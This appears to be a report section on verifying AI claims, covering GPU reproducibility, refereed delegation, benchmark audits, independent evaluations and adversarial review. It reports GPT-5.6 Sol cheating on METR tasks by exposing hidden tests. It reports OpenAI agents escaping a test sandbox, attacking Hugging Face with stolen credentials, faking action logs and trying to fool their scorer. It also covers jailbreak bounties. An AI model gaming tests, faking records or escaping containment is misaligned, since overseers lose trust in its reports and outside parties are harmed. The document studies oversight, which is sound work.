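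A language model does a vast number of such sums, many with thousands of terms. GPUs split each sum into parts, add the parts in parallel and combine the results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips with different numbers of cores or amounts of memory often add in a different order, so their results can differ even if they follow the same arithmetic standard. The differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks next if two words have almost the same score. The rest of the answer may then be completely different.

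A model can also give different answers to the same question when it runs on the same chip. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in *11th September 2025* (Willison, 2025), found that the main cause is the changing load on the server. Many engineers had assumed the cause was the unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may split its sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

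Training has further sources of variation. Zheng and colleagues found that a network fault can change the order in which GPUs combine their results. In another test, changing the number of GPUs used for a training job changed the training loss, a measure of the model's error, more than a defective GPU did. An outsider who repeats a training run on a smaller cluster therefore can't treat a different loss as evidence of a fault or of cheating.

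### Making every bit match

Developers can remove the effect of batch size by making each operation add its numbers in the same order, regardless of how many requests the server is handling. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical output from 1,000 runs of one model this way, with an overhead of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

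Some slowdowns are much larger than these averages. *CoRun* (2026) measured slowdowns of up to 36.2 times for matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for reproducible output could slow a whole batch and reduce throughput by 56%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead for DeepSeek's own versions of these operations. Although this is the developer's own claim, it is plausible because DeepSeek wrote them for its own models.

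Other systems keep the fast operations and control how the server uses them. CoRun keeps the batch shape fixed by padding empty places. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, repeats the calculation with a fixed shape, and rolls back if the results differ. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape, but doesn't guarantee the same answer at a different batch size, so anyone who repeats the run needs to know the original size. *Vosti* (2026) formally verifies that a request's output does not depend on the other requests in the batch, under stated assumptions about the GPU operations.

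Zheng and colleagues report that making training reproducible at ByteDance changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% and reduced debugging time by 70%. They fixed the random numbers, the choice of operations and the order of communication between GPUs. If two groups of GPUs then received the same data and produced different results, a hardware fault was the likely cause. This works only if the re-run keeps all these settings, which an outsider with different equipment may be unable to reproduce.

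Arun and colleagues address this problem with RepOps, a library of operations designed to give identical results on different GPUs. When it multiplies matrices, it calculates different entries of the result in parallel but adds the terms within each entry in a fixed order. They measured how much longer this took than the standard operations on Nvidia GPUs:

| Model and GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
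|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters, T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters, A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama with 8 billion parameters, A100 | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The tested version of RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU. Developers usually train large models with lower-precision numbers on thousands of GPUs, so RepOps can't yet reproduce those training runs.

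### Accepting small differences

The alternative is to accept two results if they are close enough. Lei and colleagues use this approach to check matrix multiplication. Suppose a GPU multiplies the row (2, 3) by the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2) and gets (17, 14), which adds up to 31. The checker can get the same total with less computation by adding up each row of the matrix, which gives 5 and 7, and then calculating 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31. If the GPU had returned (18, 14), its total would have been 32, which does not match the checker's.

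Rounding makes the totals differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so the checker has to allow a margin. Lei and colleagues measured the effect by adding artificial errors about as large as the normal rounding difference in a 32-bit total. The check caught 98% of these errors when it used 32-bit totals, but none when it used totals in a common 16-bit format. With the 16-bit format, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be caught at a similar rate.

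To avoid false alarms, their system uses the totals only to select suspicious calculations, which it then repeats to check for a bit-for-bit match. At ByteDance, the whole system slowed training by 0.86%, partly because it checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications. A small error can still go undetected if it doesn't make the total look suspicious.

Comparing only the final outcome misses much more. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta trained tens of models on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs and that the training losses agreed to within 0.3%. A design error in either chip is therefore unlikely to have seriously harmed the models. But similar losses don't show that the two computations were the same. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed a tenth of the values in a training run by up to 10%, the loss initially moved by less than 5%, and the difference became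 harder to see as training continued.

A margin is also weak protection against a dishonest provider, who can choose changes that stay within it. For example, a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase might barely affect the average loss.

### Settling a disagreement by recomputing one operation

If honest providers' results match exactly, a client can check a large computation that it couldn't repeat itself. Arun and colleagues do this with refereed delegation, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed for ordinary programs. The client gives the same job to two providers. If their results differ, a referee, who can be the client, finds the first point where they disagree and recomputes only that part.

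Suppose the job is a training run of 8,000 steps, and each provider saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, every 400 steps. Both send the referee a hash of each checkpoint. The hashes match at step 2,400 but not at step 2,800, so the providers first disagreed between those steps. They rerun those 400 steps and send a hash every 20 steps, then rerun the 20 steps in which the hashes first diverge and send a hash for each one. This identifies the first step where they disagree, and each provider has repeated only 420 steps, about 5% of the job.

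A single step of a large model may still be too much work for the referee, so the providers divide it into operations, such as matrix multiplications, and send a hash that covers each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the providers differ. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee recomputes the operation. If they disagree about an input or about which operation to perform, the referee can resolve the dispute using the earlier hashes and the description of the model. Either way, the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

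The method guarantees the correct result if at least one provider is honest, even if there are many others and they all cheat. A majority vote would fail in that case. If every provider is dishonest, the client may accept a wrong result, and if they all return the same one, there is no dispute. Arun and colleagues point out that the providers must also be unlikely to suffer the same fault, as they might if they rented from the same data centre. An honest provider with a defective GPU would lose the dispute, because the referee can show that its result is wrong but not whether the cause was fraud or a fault.

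Two full runs, including the overhead of RepOps, take less than ten times as much computing as one ordinary run. A cryptographic proof would remove the need for an honest second provider, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original run. The referee also needs the model's starting parameters and its training data. Many companies keep these secret, so they would have to choose a referee they trust.

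If both providers use the same type of GPU, it is easier to get their results to match exactly, but a design error in the chip could give both the same wrong result, and the referee too if it uses that chip. Using different types of GPU reduces that risk, but without something like RepOps the providers' results will differ even when both are honest. For a training run on thousands of GPUs, an outsider can currently look for an exact match only on near-identical equipment, and for an approximate match on different equipment.

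## Independent testing and adversarial review of claims without a proof

Even a rerun that matches bit for bit can't settle whether a model is safe to release or has solved a benchmark, because those verdicts also depend on which tests someone chose and how they scored the answers. A second channel for these claims therefore has to be a second test. Other people can run it with their own tasks, another harness (the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory and scores the result), and a different method, such as reading transcripts of the model's work or asking an expert to grade it. They can also have different interests, since a competitor has more reason to look for failures than the company selling the model. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models.

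### Four questions about independence

A test by another organisation may still depend heavily on the developer. Four questions show how much:

- Who chose the tasks?
- Who supplied access to the model and its logs?
- Who paid?
- Who could stop publication?

A developer can avoid tasks its model fails if it chooses the tasks, and can leave out some of the logs if it supplies them. Testers who need the developer's money, or its permission to test the next model, have a reason to be lenient. If the developer can block publication, readers may see only the favourable reports, even if each one is accurate.

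### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, on the same set of games. The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, using features that OpenAI had designed.

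The harness affected scores more than the model's reasoning effort setting did. At the "low" setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter.

OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same two features greatly improved the results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but its objection was reasonable, and ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirmed that the features make a large difference. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models through the same minimal interface, and the adapter to measure what a model can do with its developer's tools. The claim that Astra solves ARC-AGI-3 is therefore false unless the model has those tools, and even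 then it is only close to true.

Many readers saw a comparison of scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the widely repeated contrast between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had also published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI's launch page quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize based this on the adapter runs, in which Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and added that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence).

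### How to score a model that cheats

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

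| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR usually counts an attempt that involves cheating as a failure. The attempt can also be counted as a success or left out, but METR considered none of the three resulting numbers robust. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out these attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

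METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so it was less independent of OpenAI than METR's own tests were.

METR also did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post. METR understood that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had worked under the same condition when it evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

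### Benchmarks with broken tasks

Two evaluators can also agree on a score because they both used the same faulty tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests determine whether it works. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The review found serious flaws in 59.4% of these 138 problems. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

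OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory, which means they had seen some of the material in training.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. Choosing those problems also made the audit unlikely to catch the opposite fault, a test so weak that a wrong fix passes.

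OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, checked its set-up for this benchmark by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. The match made a misreported score or a badly configured test unlikely, but it couldn't reveal faults in the tasks, because both organisations had used the same ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the company's recommendation.

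The best models had scored 80.3%, although only about 70% of the tasks were sound. Even if they solved every sound task, they must also have passed about a third of the broken ones, perhaps because the tests were too weak or because the models guessed an unstated requirement.

OpenAI had mixed interests in these audits. It had a reason to look for tests that reject correct answers, because they make its models look worse than they are, but it also had to retract its own advice. Outsiders can inspect the public tasks for themselves.

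### AI-written papers and expert graders

Some developers have tested AI systems as researchers by submitting the systems' papers to conferences without telling reviewers which papers are AI-written. In 2025, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better-informed graders. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference.

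The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

These rejections don't prove that the workshop reviewers were wrong, since those reviewers judged different papers by a different system. But ordinary peer review is inconsistent. In two experiments, the NeurIPS conference gave the same submissions to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. AI systems can also produce papers cheaply. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits ten of them has about a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, and doesn't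 have to disclose the rejections.

The new method has weaknesses too. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew an AI system had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision, so the graders' bias is unlikely to explain the result.

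### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a report on the attack, and METR published another with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two reports and notes that Hugging Face had published its own account on 29 July.

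The August reports agree on the main events. An unreleased research model led the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The agents communicated through an improvised message board on a server meant for software packages. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible, which encouraged them to look for ways around the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Until then, the public had thought that only one or two agents were involved, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

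The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check their methods. METR says they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because better protection of the answers would not have removed the motive METR describes.

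OpenAI's and METR's accounts also seem to conflict on tampering. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR found faked records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts it received, though all the cases were small tests. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received.

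#### Which evidence the reports shared

OpenAI supplied all of METR's transcripts and messages, and its staff explained how they had collected them. OpenAI's report also drew on METR's findings, although METR had not seen that report before publication. Where the two agree, they are mostly interpreting the same evidence. METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and could not rule out that the model had given misleading answers.

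METR found a way to test whether the evidence was complete. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which were in the first set. METR then picked 100 messages from the board at random and checked whether its transcripts included the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that they covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. An evaluator can run the same check whenever a developer supplies two kinds of record, but the check won't catch an omission that affects both.

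Hugging Face had separate evidence from its own servers. When OpenAI found stolen credentials among its agents' files on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. This match between the two companies' records is the best evidence of who carried out the attack. It provides little evidence of the agents' motives, for which the transcripts are the main source.

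The four questions give different answers for the checks described so far:

| Check | Who chose the tasks or questions | Who supplied the model or data | Payment | Who could stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize on GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | OpenAI | None, under METR's usual policy | OpenAI, for conclusions based on non-public information |
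| METR and Redwood on the attack | Agreed with OpenAI, which set the dates | OpenAI | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| OpenAI's benchmark audits | OpenAI | OpenAI, using public tasks | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Evaluators can avoid much of this dependence by paying for a public model like any other customer. But then they can test it only after its release, usually without seeing its full reasoning or the company's internal logs.

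### Adversarial review as a procedure

In an adversarial review, someone has the job of showing that a claim is wrong. The procedure has five steps:

1. The claimant writes down the claim and what would refute it.
2. An organiser assigns someone to argue against it.
3. The objector gets the access needed to test the claim.
4. The objector earns more for a valid refutation than for agreeing.
5. The claimant answers each objection in writing, and someone else decides whether the answer is adequate.

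The claim "This model is safe to release" is too vague for the first step. The claim "No single prompting method will make this model answer all ten of these forbidden questions" is precise enough, because one working method would refute it. But this narrower claim could be true even if the model is unsafe, just as a formal statement can be weaker than the announced theorem.

#### Bounties

A bounty lets anyone act as the objector. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get past one of its models' filters and obtain detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. But the filters also blocked too many harmless requests, so Anthropic changed them. In February 2025 it invited the public to attack the new version, with eight questions. Of 339 participants, four succeeded on all eight, one of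 them with a single general method, so the first version's result had been little evidence of how well the second would hold up. Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total.

An unclaimed bounty is more reassuring if the participants were likely to find a serious flaw had there been one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system has such a flaw. If the bounty had an 80% chance of exposing it and nobody claims the reward, the chance that the system has the flaw falls to about 8%. If the bounty had only a 20% chance of exposing it, the figure falls only to about 26%. A company should therefore publish how many people took part, how long they spent and what access they had, as well as whether anyone won.

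A bounty also encourages people to look only for what its rules reward. Someone who can earn more by selling or using a flaw has little reason to report it. But some people raise objections without a prize, as Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed.

#### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and write down their predictions before seeing the results. One such project compared two leading theories of consciousness. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions, and other laboratories tested them on 256 people. The results, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories. The project took about seven years, and neither side gave up its theory.

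The Forecasting Research Institute applied a similar approach to the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It brought together 22 people, half of them worried and half sceptical, for eight weeks in 2023. The groups ended almost as far apart as they had started, with median estimates of 20% and 0.12%, but they identified questions whose answers would change some minds. One was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This method is too slow for a decision about next month's release, but it can show in advance which test results both sides would accept as evidence.

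#### Review of safety cases

Reviewers of a safety case can challenge individual steps of its argument, such as an assumption that a monitoring program would detect sabotage. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, with a review by METR. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised weaknesses in the supporting argument that a test score alone would not have exposed.

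The review helps only if someone actually carries it out. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger and that QinetiQ had approved it without reading BAE's reports. Asking reviewers of an AI safety case to record which evidence they opened and which objections they raised would make this kind of failure easier to notice.

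### What AI reviewers find and miss

AI reviewers can read far more than people can. Many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and METR's team had only six days at OpenAI. The investigators thought a similar study would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI help.

In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents and human engineers both reviewed 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious. The agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. The largest difference was in tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which engineers named as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Missing these tests is worrying because they make models look better than they are. The engineers may have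 been too strict in some cases. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

METR's AI analysts made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were analyzing. When an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, the AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

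In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human graders later raised, but the agents writing the papers added caveats instead of changing their approach. This suggests AI reviewers are most useful for finding possible problems. People still have to decide which problems are serious, whether a reply resolves them, and whether evidence is missing. Using AI reviewers from several developers should help, though different models often make the same mistakes.

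### Pledges and laws on outside checks

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Embedding could give evaluators earlier access and let them choose what to examine next, instead of waiting for the company to send files. Their independence will still depend on who pays them and whether they can publish without the company's approval.

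Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary, non-binding White House accord that includes the use of an external auditor. Illinois law will require audits of AI developers starting in 2028. A legal requirement is harder to drop when an audit becomes inconvenient, but its value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and who selects them.

### Security, delay and captured auditors

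Companies have good reasons to limit outsiders' access. A model's weights are valuable and potentially dangerous, and attackers could use a detailed report to repeat a breach. Evaluators can reduce these risks by working on the company's premises and requesting data instead of connecting directly to its systems, as METR did at OpenAI. They can also remove sensitive details and tell readers whether the omissions affect the conclusions. Keeping outsiders away doesn't make a company secure. For example, the Hugging Face attack began in one of OpenAI's own internal tests.

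Outside checks also take time. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. METR's own experience shows that a rushed investigation can miss errors. Its investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and they did not learn until their third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent. A company could avoid some of the delay by bringing evaluators in during development, so that they already know its systems when a release or an incident requires a quick answer.

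The most serious objection is that auditors may come to serve the companies they audit. METR acknowledges that it wanted companies to keep inviting outside investigators and that this affected judgement calls as it edited its report, though it stands by its conclusions. Paying auditors won't remove the pressure if the company can choose a more agreeable auditor next time.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their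 pollution. AI audits could use the same arrangement, with a regulator or an industry fund paying the auditors and a second team repeating some of the tests. Random assignment will be difficult as long as few organisations have the skills to audit AI, and judging an AI model is harder than measuring factory emissions.
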